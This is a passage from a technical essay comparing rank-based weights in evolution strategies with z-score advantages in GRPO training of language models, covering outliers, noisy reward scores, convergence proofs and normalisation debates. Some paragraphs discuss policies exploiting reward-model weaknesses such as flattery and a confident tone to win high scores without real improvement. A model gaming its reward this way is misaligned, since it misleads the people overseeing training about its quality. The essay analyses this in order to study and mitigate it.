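Ollivier and colleagues object to maximising average fitness because averages "can be unduly influenced by extreme values". Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009) argue in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* that when fitness fluctuates wildly, extreme values disproportionately distort the gradient, which can cause premature convergence or numerical instability. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking the returns "removes the influence of outlier individuals in each population" and makes the search less likely to get stuck in local optima early in training.

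An extreme score can cause premature convergence, which is easiest to see in one dimension. For a candidate $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the derivative of the log-density with respect to $\log\sigma$ is $z^2-1$. A positive weight on that candidate therefore narrows the search if it lies within one standard deviation of the mean, as 68% of draws do. When one raw score is much larger than the others, the update will usually narrow the search around that one candidate, and the higher the score, the more the search narrows. A search that narrows too early may never sample better regions further away.

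This reasoning is sound, but none of the three papers supports it with a measured comparison. Sun and colleagues say they found that rank-based weights worked best, but they used the same ones in every experiment they report (zero for the worse half, rising linearly across the better half). Ollivier and colleagues argue from theory, and Salimans and colleagues give no figures for their claim.

*Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim and comes closer to testing it. The paper uses a mixture of Gaussians to search for many peaks at once, and compares runs with and without rank-based weights. On a function with 16 peaks, using 16 Gaussians, the version with ranks found 13.4 peaks on average and the version without found 14.7. On a simpler function with three equally high peaks, the version with ranks did slightly better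 when using three Gaussians. The version without ranks also used the function's second derivatives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. It also didn't include noisy scores.

Salimans and colleagues also overstate how well ranking protects against outliers. Ranking limits an outlier's weight, but a candidate with an extremely high return still gets the largest weight in the population. A median, by contrast, doesn't depend on how far away an outlier lies and barely moves when one appears.

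### One extreme score among eight

Suppose a reward model scores eight responses 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.7 and 9.0. The mean is 1.475 and the standard deviation is 2.85. The table compares the z-scores with those for the same group if the top score were 0.8. The linear ranks are scaled so that their squares average 1, like those of the z-scores.

| Score | z-score, top score 0.8 | z-score, top score 9.0 | Linear rank, either case |
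|---|---|---|---|
| top | 1.53 | 2.64 | 1.53 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | −0.27 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | −0.41 | −0.65 |
| 0.2 | −1.09 | −0.45 | −1.09 |
| 0.1 | −1.53 | −0.48 | −1.53 |

With evenly spaced scores, z-scores and linear ranks agree exactly. When the top score rises to 9.0, its z-score less than doubles, but every other response gets a negative weight. The second-best response goes from 1.09 to −0.27, so the update makes it less likely relative to responses the policy didn't sample. Its weight turns negative once the top score passes 2.8, because the group mean then exceeds 0.7. The differences among the other seven responses also shrink by a factor of about 12, so the update depends little on which of them is better. With the linear rank weights that Choi and colleagues use, which run from 2 to −2,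 the second-best response gets 1.43 in both cases.

An extremely low score has the opposite effect. If one of eight responses scores −8.1 and the other seven score between 0.2 and 0.8, all seven get positive weights, including the second-worst.

The effect of outliers depends on how often they occur. Suppose the policy keeps producing groups like these, and a share $p$ of them contain the score of 9.0 in place of 0.8. Under z-scores, the average weight of the response that scores 0.7 stays positive until $p$ exceeds 80%. An occasional outlier therefore removes most of the training signal about the other responses in its group, but it doesn't reverse the overall direction of training on them. If we subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the threshold is only 24%.

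### How large a z-score can get

The outlier's own z-score would hardly have grown if the reward model had given it 9,000 instead of 9.0. No z-score in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. To prove this, let $z_1$ be the outlier's z-score. The z-scores sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ sum to $-z_1$. The squares sum to $G$, so the other squares sum to $G-z_1^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

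$$z_1^2=\Big(\sum_{i=2}^{G} z_i\Big)^2\le (G-1)\sum_{i=2}^{G}z_i^2=(G-1)(G-z_1^2),$$

and rearranging gives $z_1^2\le G-1$. The outlier reaches the bound when all the other scores are equal. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation. The bound is then slightly lower, at $(G-1)/\sqrt G$.)

With eight responses, a z-score cannot exceed 2.65, and the score of 9.0 has a z-score within 0.01 of that bound. If only one of the eight answers is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its z-score equals the bound. Z-scores therefore give nearly the same weight to the only correct answer to a hard question as to a large error by a reward model.

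The next table shows how the comparison changes with group size. The last two columns give the outlier's share of the total absolute weight. Under z-scores, this share is always half if the outlier is the only response above the mean, because the weights sum to zero.

| Group size | Largest possible z-score | Largest weight in Choi and colleagues' scheme | Outlier's share, z-scores | Outlier's share, linear ranks |
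|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 2 | 50% | 22% |
| 30 | 5.39 | 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 64 | 7.94 | 2 | 50% | 3% |

In a group of eight responses, ranking lowers the outlier's weight only from 2.64 to 2 and mostly benefits the other seven. Limiting the outlier's weight matters much more in a group of 64, as in the *DeepSeekMath* runs.

Choi and colleagues say that z-scores become more sensitive to outliers as groups grow, but they trained with groups of eight, where the difference is small. Their theory also understates the problem because it assumes that extreme z-scores are very rare. Under that assumption, they show that the largest z-score grows only like $\sqrt{\log G}$. If scores follow a normal distribution, for instance, the best of 64 is on average only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. But the assumption excludes the outliers that ranking is supposed to guard against, for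 which the relevant bound is $\sqrt{G-1}$.

### Right and wrong extremes

The analysis so far has not depended on whether the score of 9.0 is correct. If it is, the response is exceptional, the other seven are below average, and z-scores correctly push them down. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 8.3 between the top two responses means annotators would prefer the best one about 4,000 times as often as the second-best.

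When a gap between two reward-model scores implies odds of 4,000 to 1, the size of the gap is mostly extrapolation, because checking it would take thousands of comparisons between similar pairs. This is a reason to doubt an extreme score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

Let the seven ordinary scores be correct, and consider three possible true values for the response that scored 9.0. Suppose the policy gives the eight responses equal probability and can adjust each one separately. A small update then changes the average true score in proportion to $\frac18\sum_i w_i t_i$, where $t_i$ is the true score of response $i$. With both sets of weights on the same scale, the results are:

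| True score of the response that scored 9.0 | Change under z-scores | Change under linear ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +2.85 | +1.79 |
| 0 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| −9.0 | −3.09 | −1.64 |

If the score is correct, ranking loses more than a third of the improvement. If the response is actually the worst of the eight by a small margin, ranking turns a slight loss into a slight gain, because the seven correct scores outweigh the one error. If the response is actually terrible, ranking roughly halves the damage, but the update still makes the policy worse.

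In the last two cases, ranking limits the size of the error but leaves its direction unchanged. The reward model scored the wrong response highest, so that response still gets the largest weight under any sensible scheme.

The table also shows how often extreme scores must be wrong for ranks to do better on average. If the errors all involve responses with a true score of 0, more than 84% of extreme scores must be errors. If they involve responses with a true score of −9, the threshold falls to 42%. These thresholds are specific to this example and assume that value is linear in the true score, but they show that the case for ranks depends on how often extreme scores are wrong and how bad the responses behind them are.

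In larger groups, ranking helps more when an extreme score is wrong and loses more when it is correct. If the reward model gives an enormous score to the worst of 64 responses with evenly spaced true scores, the rank weights still have a correlation of 0.91 with the weights that the true scores would produce, compared with −0.21 for z-scores. For eight responses, the correlations are 0.33 and −0.58. But if the enormous score is correct, the rank weights for the group of 64 have a correlation of only 0.21 with the correct weights, and most of the possible improvement is lost.

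Ranking limits how much an overrated response can change the policy in one update, but not over many updates. As long as that response outscores everything else, its average rank weight stays positive, and the policy produces it more and more often until the KL penalty stops the increase. Ranking delays this, which may help a developer who is watching the outputs.

### Clipping and other bounded weights

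If the only aim is to limit an outlier's influence, other methods can do so while keeping some information about the gaps between scores. The table shows several of them applied to the group with the score of 9.0. Only the proportions within each row matter.

| Weights | Score 9.0 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-scores | 2.64 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| z-scores clipped at ±2 | 2.00 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
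| distance from the median, rescaled, clipped at ±2 | 2.00 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| average predicted win probability minus ½ | 0.437 | 0.002 | −0.127 |
| linear ranks, from 2 to −2 | 2.00 | 1.43 | −2.00 |

Clipping the z-scores does nothing for the other seven responses, because the outlier has already inflated the mean and standard deviation. Clipping the raw scores first would work, but the developer would have to know in advance which scores are too high. The third row avoids both problems by subtracting the median score and dividing by the median distance from it. A single outlier barely affects either quantity. This method gives nearly the same weights as ranking here, but unlike ranking, it would still give two near-tied responses similar weights. It fails when more than half of the scores are equal, because the median distance is then zero. Predicted win probabilities also cap the outlier,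 but they give the second-best response a weight close to zero, because the reward model predicts narrow wins over six responses and a near-certain loss to one. A developer who trusts moderate gaps but not extreme ones therefore has a reason to prefer the median method to ranking.

### Noise that changes the order

None of these transformations can correct a wrong ranking. Evolution strategy researchers have studied this problem for decades, because measurements of a real machine or a random simulation often put candidates in the wrong order.

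Arnold and Beyer, in *On the Effects of Outliers on Evolutionary Optimization*, analysed how an evolution strategy with truncation selection climbs a spherical peak in many dimensions. Each score contains an independent error drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. With such errors, an update that used raw scores as weights would have no expected value.

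Arnold and Beyer compared the strategy's performance under errors with outliers and under normally distributed errors, and found no qualitatively new effects. In both cases, the amount of noise the strategy can tolerate grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, and the best fraction of candidates to keep rises from about 27% without noise to 50% at the point where progress stops. This is the best theoretical support for the argument that ranking is robust to outliers, though it concerns truncation selection and includes no comparison with z-scores.

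More candidates help because the strategy averages the steps of all those it selects. These steps tend slightly toward higher fitness, while their other components are random and largely cancel. The strategy can then take larger steps, which make the true differences between candidates larger relative to the noise.

One might expect that scoring each candidate several times would work as well. Arnold and Beyer compared three ways to spend 40 evaluations per generation: 40 candidates scored once, 20 scored twice, and 10 scored four times. Scoring 40 candidates once was the most efficient under both kinds of noise. Under Cauchy noise, averaging repeated scores is useless, because the average of several Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. (The median of many draws does settle down, so it is the safer way to combine repeated scores.)

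They add that the result may not hold for strategies that keep candidates for several generations without scoring them again. A candidate that once got a lucky score could then stay on top indefinitely. *Multiobjective evolutionary algorithm for the optimization of noisy combustion processes* (Büche, Stoll and colleagues, 2002) addresses this with an algorithm designed to withstand outlier measurements. The algorithm re-evaluates solutions and limits each one's lifetime according to how many others it dominates. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

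Re-evaluation can also reveal how reliable the ranking is. Hansen and colleagues built this into CMA-ES in *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (2009). Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Score a few of the candidates in each generation a second time.
2. Rank the old and new scores together, and measure how far each re-evaluated candidate has moved.
3. If the candidates move more than a set threshold, spend more time on each evaluation or increase the step size $\sigma$, so that the true differences stand out from the noise.

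If the response that scored 9.0 got 0.35 the second time, for example, it would fall from first place to fifth, and the algorithm would treat the ranking as unreliable. Because the method uses only changes in rank, it works for any distribution of noise. It needs few extra evaluations, and Hansen and colleagues report that it prevents premature convergence. They tested it on standard functions and then used it to tune the feedback control of a combustion experiment.

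Independent errors with a mean of zero are easy to handle. In *A general noise model and its effects on evolution strategy performance* (2006), Arnold and Beyer studied noise that may be skewed or biased, and described its effects as largely unexplored. A bias shared by every candidate doesn't change the ranking. But reward-model errors are mostly biases that favour some candidates over others, which can change the ranking and which repeated measurements don't average out.

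### A judge that repeats its mistakes

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so the method of Hansen and colleagues would find no changes in rank and treat the ranking as perfectly reliable, even if the top response was nonsense. If the policy writes the same overrated response again, the reward model will overrate it again. Such repeated errors accumulate over many updates instead of tending to cancel as independent errors do.

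Sampling more responses doesn't solve this either. If 1% of a policy's responses exploit a weakness in the reward model, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. In Arnold and Beyer's model, the errors of different candidates are independent, so averaging over more candidates removes their effect. But responses that exploit the same weakness share a feature, such as flattery or a confident tone, and an update that averages over them reinforces that feature.

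Re-evaluation is informative only if something about the evaluation changes. For example, people usually choose the settings of a support vector machine classifier by measuring its accuracy on data held out from training. If the split between training and held-out data is fixed, the measurement is deterministic, so re-evaluation repeats its errors. Glasmachers and Igel, in *Uncertainty Handling in Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, deliberately made this objective random and optimised it using CMA-ES with uncertainty handling. The search avoided premature convergence and produced more accurate classifiers than strategies without uncertainty handling.

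The equivalent for a reward model would be to vary things that shouldn't affect a response's quality, for example by scoring a paraphrase of the response or using several reward models trained on different samples of the comparisons. If one model ranks a response first and another ranks it fifth, its top rank deserves less weight. A developer could use each response's median rank across the models, or reduce all the weights for groups where the models disagree.

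Comparing repeated evaluations catches only the errors that differ between them. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers regardless of content, every reward model trained on their choices would probably learn the same preference, and the models would make the same ranking errors. Finding such errors requires new information, such as judgements from more careful annotators. Those judgements are most useful for the responses that the reward model ranks highest, because these get the largest weights and are also the most likely to have been overrated.

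How much the highest-scoring response is overrated depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose true quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring of eight responses then has an average true quality of about 1.0 and an average error of about 1.0. For the highest-scoring of 64, both averages are about 1.7, so choosing from a larger group still yields a better response. If the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, the highest score in a large group is almost always due to a large error, and the response that received it has about average true quality.

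Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy trained with a KL penalty can get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference policy, though the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. The quantile rewards that Matrenok and colleagues proposed in 2025 are capped at 1, but the policy can still learn the errors. If the top 1% of responses all owed their scores to errors, training on ranks would still make those responses more common.

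## Stable step sizes

With raw scores as weights, the size of an update depends on the units of the score. If an engineer records a machine's output in grams instead of kilograms, every weight becomes 1,000 times larger and so does the step. Rank-based shaping uses the same list of weights on every problem and in every generation, so changing the units doesn't change the step, and one learning rate can work for many problems.

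A change of units is easy to correct with a single adjustment. Changes in the spread of the scores during a run are harder to correct, because a learning rate that suits the start may be far too high or too low later. The best analysis of this problem finds a large benefit from rank weights, but the benefit doesn't come from ranking itself.

### Raw fitness slows the search down

Beyer, in *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014, revised 2020), studied natural-gradient evolution strategies in an idealised limit with infinitely many candidates and infinitely small steps. In this limit, the search distribution follows a differential equation with no sampling noise. He solved this equation for quadratic objectives in any number of dimensions. The one-dimensional case $f(x)=-x^2$, which peaks at zero, shows the main argument. Let the search distribution have mean $m$ and variance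 $v$.

1. The average fitness is $J=-m^2-v$.
2. Its plain gradient is $-2m$ with respect to the mean and $-1$ with respect to the variance.
3. The natural gradient multiplies these by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is $v$ for the mean and $2v^2$ for the variance. This gives
$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-2vm,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-2v^2 .$$
4. The second equation doesn't involve $m$. It is equivalent to $\frac{d}{dt}\frac1v=2$, so a search that starts with $v=1$ has $v(t)=\frac{1}{1+2t}$.
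5. Putting this into the first equation gives $m(t)=\frac{m(0)}{1+2t}$.

The distance to the peak therefore falls only like $1/t$. It reaches a tenth of its initial value at $t=4.5$, a thousandth at about 500 and a millionth at about 500,000.

The search slows down as it narrows because the differences between raw scores shrink. Close to the peak, a search with standard deviation $s$ produces scores with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2\,s^2$, which is about 0.014 for $s=0.1$ and about 0.0000014 for $s=0.001$. The weights in the update shrink accordingly, so the search takes longer and longer to narrow further.

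The plain gradient doesn't have this problem. With it, the mean approaches the peak exponentially, as $e^{-2t}$, but the variance falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at $t=1$, when 14% of the distance is still left. Describing the distribution by its standard deviation instead of its variance prevents this. But Beyer shows that in several dimensions the cloud of samples then flattens towards the direction in which the fitness function curves least. The natural gradient keeps the cloud in the right proportions but is slower.

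### Dividing by the spread restores the speed

Beyer then replaced raw fitness with Arnold's rank weights, the expected order statistics of a normal distribution. The key step is short:

1. Suppose the scores in a very large population follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$. A candidate with score $f$ then outscores a share $\Phi\big(\frac{f-\bar f}{\sigma_f}\big)$ of the population.
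2. In a large population, Arnold's weight for a candidate that outscores a share $s$ of the others is $\Phi^{-1}(s)$.
3. The two functions cancel, which leaves the weight $\frac{f-\bar f}{\sigma_f}$.

This is the z-score. Subtracting $\bar f$ has no effect on the expected update, so the only change from raw fitness is that the whole update is divided by $\sigma_f$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\frac{2vm}{\sigma_f},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-\frac{2v^2}{\sigma_f},\qquad \sigma_f=\sqrt{4vm^2+2v^2}.$$

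The first two equations imply that $m/v$ stays constant. As both shrink, the term $4vm^2$ becomes negligible and $\sigma_f$ approaches $\sqrt2\,v$. The second equation then becomes $dv/dt\approx-\sqrt2\,v$, so $v$ decays exponentially, and the mean decays at the same rate. In $N$ dimensions the rate is $\sqrt{2/N}$.

The table compares the two versions for a search that starts with $m=1$ and $v=1$. The two columns measure time in different units, so only the growth down each column matters.

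| Remaining distance to the peak | Time with raw fitness | Time after dividing by $\sigma_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | 5.5 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 500,000 | 10.4 |

With raw fitness, the average score improves at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, $4vm^2+2v^2$. When fitness is divided by the standard deviation of the scores, the rate equals that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the second rate is 1,000 times the first.

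The normality assumption holds exactly on a uniform slope, and approximately on a high-dimensional quadratic if no single direction dominates. On a one-dimensional quadratic, the scores are far from normal, so Arnold's weights and z-scores differ. But the equations with $\sigma_f$ hold exactly for z-scores under any distribution, because dividing every score by the same number divides the gradient by that number.

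Ranks give fast convergence because they cancel the spread of the scores, which a z-score also does. Beyer drew this conclusion too. Early natural evolution strategies already subtracted an average score, and he attributes their slow convergence to not also dividing by the standard deviation. He suggested building a version that standardises the scores without ranking them.

Some rank weights also set a bad step size. Fixed weights set the step only relative to the current spread of the candidates, and that spread can become too large or too small. Beyer found that truncation at the top half leads to the same equations on a quadratic, with a convergence rate about 20% lower. On a uniform slope, however, the fraction of candidates kept determines whether the search keeps climbing. If it keeps less than half, the spread grows and the search accelerates uphill, whereas keeping more than half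 shrinks the spread until the search stops, even though the slope continues forever. A search that keeps the best three quarters travels only about three of its initial standard deviations in total.

These results describe infinite populations, and Beyer warns against transferring them directly to real algorithms. In his equations, the time to reach a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In earlier analyses of evolution strategies with finite populations on a spherical peak, that time grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

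### Convergence proofs for rank-based strategies

Later work has proved exponential convergence for finite populations. Papers call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the distance falls along a straight line. In *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*, Toure, Auger and Hansen (2021) analysed strategies that average several of the best candidates and adapt the step size $\sigma$ but keep the cloud spherical. They considered functions with one peak where zooming in on the peak never changes which of two points is better.

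On such a function, a search at distance 1 with step size 0.1 and a search at distance 0.001 with step size 0.0001 get the same ranking from the same random draws, so they multiply $\sigma$ by the same factor. The process therefore behaves statistically the same way at every scale. Toure and colleagues proved that the ratio of distance to step size settles into a stable distribution, so the logarithm of the distance changes at a constant average rate.

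Their main condition is that $\sigma$ tends to grow on a uniform slope. For the step-size rule that compares the selected steps with random ones, this means that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i z_{(i)}\Big)^2\Big]>\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $z_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge z_{(n)}$ are sorted draws from a standard normal distribution. The default CMA-ES weights for the mean satisfy this easily. With eight candidates, the left side is at least 1.15 and the right side is 0.38. The theorem doesn't determine whether the constant rate is one of convergence or divergence, which Toure and colleagues leave to simulation.

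The same argument covers more functions with ranks than with z-scores, because a proof for one function then holds for every order-preserving transformation of it. With z-scores, the argument requires that zooming in rescale every score difference by a common factor. This is true of $-x^2$ and $-x^6$ but not of $-(x^2+x^4)$, although all three put points in the same order.

*Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, November 2026) extended the result to smooth functions with many peaks. A search that starts close enough to a peak with a small enough step size converges to that peak exponentially fast, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the function looks more and more like a quadratic over the region being sampled, and the proof shows that a search on the function and a search on the quadratic then almost always rank their candidates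 identically. The theorem covers a strategy that doesn't adapt the shape of its sampling cloud, and it requires a small learning rate for the mean and slow changes of $\sigma$. In 2024, Gissler had also proved linear convergence of CMA-ES itself on quadratic functions.

In *Beyond IGO-Flow*, Kimura and Akimoto (2026) studied Beyer's setting of infinite populations and quadratic objectives, but with steps of a fixed, finite size. They used truncation selection and a fully adaptable covariance matrix. They proved that each step improves the average score by at least a fixed fraction of the scores' standard deviation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the best 30% of candidates selected, that fraction is about 1.6%. The covariance matrix therefore shrinks to zero.

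The proof that the mean reaches the peak needs the extra assumption that the cloud isn't too elongated too much of the time. In ten-dimensional simulations, when the search started far from the peak with a large learning rate, the cloud could become very elongated before the mean arrived. A smaller learning rate avoided this, so even with rank weights, one learning rate doesn't suit every starting point.

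### A search that scales without ranking

The spread of the scores falls during the search in Beyer's example, but Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that it can also rise when simulated robots are trained to walk. Their method, Augmented Random Search, works much like the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. It shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and runs the robot both times. It then moves the parameters in proportion to the difference in reward. It divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards collected for that step, and doesn't rank them.

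On the humanoid robot, that standard deviation rose during training. Once a policy walks well, some small changes to it still make the robot fall early and lose most of its reward. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the steps at iteration 300 would have been about 1,000 times larger than those at the start. Mania and colleagues expected a tuned step-size schedule to work as well, but they wanted to avoid the tuning.

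Augmented Random Search needed fewer simulated time steps than the strategy of Salimans and colleagues on all four robots in the comparison, by factors of about 5 to 23. This improvement can't be attributed to the division alone, because the method also used linear policies instead of neural networks and, on some robots, rescaled the policy's inputs or ignored the least promising directions. Still, the comparison shows that a search of this kind can do very well without ranks.

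Mania and colleagues also object to ranking. Dividing a step by a single number changes only its length, but ranking changes its direction too, which they say makes it hard to know what objective the algorithm is optimising. They raise the same objection to Adam, the optimiser that Salimans and colleagues used with ranks.

### What language-model training already has

If the benefit comes from dividing by the spread, GRPO already has it. Its advantages keep the same overall size even if the reward model's scores double, or spread ten times as widely late in training as at the start, so replacing z-scores with ranks can't make that size any more stable.

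Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also helps keep step sizes stable. For each parameter, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow by that factor, so the step barely changes. A change in the reward model's units therefore doesn't require a new learning rate, even when training uses raw score differences.

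Adam only partly protects step sizes from changes in gradient scale. A sudden jump in scale still affects them until Adam's running averages adjust. Adam also rescales only the total gradient, so it can't correct the balance between its components. If the advantages double while the KL penalty stays the same, the penalty has half as much weight relative to the advantages as before. If one prompt's scores vary ten times as much as another's, Adam can't equalize the two prompts' influence.

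Unlike Augmented Random Search, which divides the whole step by one number, GRPO divides each prompt's scores by a different number. This changes how much each prompt counts and therefore the direction of the combined update.

### Near-ties get a full-size update

Suppose a reward model gives eight responses the scores 3.00, 3.01, and so on up to 3.07. Z-scoring and linear ranking both give these responses the same values as if the scores were 0, 1, and so on up to 7, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts that, with a gap of 0.07, annotators would prefer the best response to the worst only 51.7% of the time.

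The KL penalty also restrains the policy less on such a prompt. The standard deviation here is 0.023, so by Vojnovic and Yun's result for large groups, the penalty is about 44 times weaker than it would be with raw score differences.

Full-size weights are appropriate for an evolution strategy even when scores differ only slightly. Scores near a peak are close together because the candidates are close together, and if $f$ is free of noise, even tiny differences show which direction increases $f$. The steps still shrink as the candidates get closer together, because the natural-gradient step of the mean is a weighted sum of their offsets from it. With $\sigma=0.001$, the mean moves by about 0.001, however large the weights are relative to the scores.

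A language model has no such $\sigma$. Eight responses can differ completely in wording and content and still get nearly equal scores, either because they are equally good or because the reward model doesn't detect which is better. When this happens, nothing shrinks the step for that prompt. Developers often lower the learning rate during training, but this affects every prompt alike.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as a true value plus random noise, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$. If the true values in a group have variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, noise accounts for a share $\tau^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of the variance of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change this share within a group, but it matters because the update sums over many groups.

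Suppose the scores for two prompts both contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the true values have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and only 0.1 on the second.

| | Clear differences | Near-ties | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Noise as a share of squared weights, score minus mean | 8% | 90% | 15% |
| Noise as a share of squared weights, z-scores | 8% | 90% | 49% |

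Subtracting only the mean gives the prompt with nearly tied scores little influence, so most of the update reflects true differences. Z-scores and ranks give both prompts equal influence, so about half of the update is noise.

The paper tested this by removing the division while training on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Win rates on two chat benchmarks improved, and responses became more diverse. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. The paper concludes that dividing helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together.

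Image generation has the same problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that reward models give very similar scores to similar images made from one prompt, and that GRPO turns these small gaps into large advantages when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The policy then exploits whatever produced the gaps. The paper calls this "illusory advantage" and proposes training on pairwise preferences between images instead of individual scores. That helps only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. Ranking the same scores would not solve the problem, because the order of near-ties is mostly noise.

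A related failure occurs when developers add a small bonus to the main reward. Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, so each scores only a bonus $c\,b_i$, where the coefficient $c$ is small. The z-score of $c\,b_i$ equals the z-score of $b_i$, so the coefficient cancels, and a bonus meant to be minor determines the entire update for that group. Ranking the scores also removes the coefficient.

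*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports what z-scoring rewards can do to language-model agents trained with GRPO and a small extra reward for predictions. When the extra reward's coefficient was varied over a tenfold range, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and training collapsed at every setting. Advantages could get that large because the software computed z-scores over the steps of all attempts together, up to 200 samples, and a z-score among 200 samples can reach about 14. Rank weights from 2 to −2 would have limited the advantages to a magnitude of 2, but the coefficient would still have had no effect.

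### The argument over GRPO's division

The best-known criticism of the division is that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group mean but skips the division.

Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length, a division that favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. In tests on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched GRPO's accuracy with shorter responses, especially when they were incorrect. The shorter responses are consistent with removing the length division, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

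*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. The advantages stay bounded, but when the scores are nearly tied, a little noise can reverse which responses get positive advantages, and the update then changes direction without getting smaller.

Later work partly defends the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what it does to right-or-wrong rewards in large groups. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

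$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, and Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$. Both are highest when the policy solves every prompt. Before that, GRPO gives an improvement of one percentage point about five times as much weight at $p=1\%$ as at $p=50\%$. On this account, the difficulty bias is a choice about which prompts to emphasise. (Linear ranks with averaged ties make the same choice as Dr. GRPO here.)

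Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. They argue that prompts whose rewards vary more also have more sharply curved objectives. Large steps are riskier on those prompts, and the division shortens them. They proved that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division, and they confirmed the link between variance and curvature on two sets of mathematics problems. The gain may be small in practice. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the differences between normalisation schemes were not statistically significant, which Ge and Liang attribute to prompts too similar for the division to matter.

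Neither defence covers near-tied scores from a reward model. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, a low standard deviation means the prompt is very easy or very hard, and the rare answer that differs from the rest is informative. With reward-model scores, it may mean only that the responses are about equally good. The best treatment of low-spread groups therefore depends on where the scores come from. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends removing prompts with low reward variance from training, or adjusting the standard deviation in the denominator. Choi and colleagues instead give such groups the full range of rank weights.

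Dividing by the standard deviation also has effects that no learning rate can undo. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where training settles when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers. The division moved that point by up to 0.19. Policies trained with a nine-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the predicted point.

Normalising scores over a whole batch gives stable steps without amplifying near-ties. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages this way rather than separately for each question. A developer can subtract each prompt's mean score and then divide all the results by one standard deviation for the batch. The update then has a fixed overall size, as in Augmented Random Search, and a group of near-ties still contributes only a small share of it. In the example with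 two prompts, noise would again make up 15% of the squared weights instead of 49%. However, as with raw score differences, a few prompts with very large gaps could dominate a batch.

### GOPO's larger gradients

Choi and colleagues instead prove that their rank weights give larger gradients than GRPO's z-scores, particularly in small groups, and link this to faster training. The proof compares the average squared advantage under the two methods.

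For z-scores, this average is always 1. For the rank weights, write the advantage of the response with rank $i$ in a group of $G$ responses as

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(i-1)}{G-1}=\frac{4}{G-1}\Big(\frac{G+1}{2}-i\Big).$$

The numbers in the last bracket are evenly spaced around zero with a gap of 1, and the average of their squares is $\frac{G^2-1}{12}$. Therefore

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{16}{(G-1)^2}\cdot\frac{G^2-1}{12}=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)} .$$

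With eight responses, as in their experiments, the result is 1.71. It is 4 for two responses and approaches 1.33 for very large groups.

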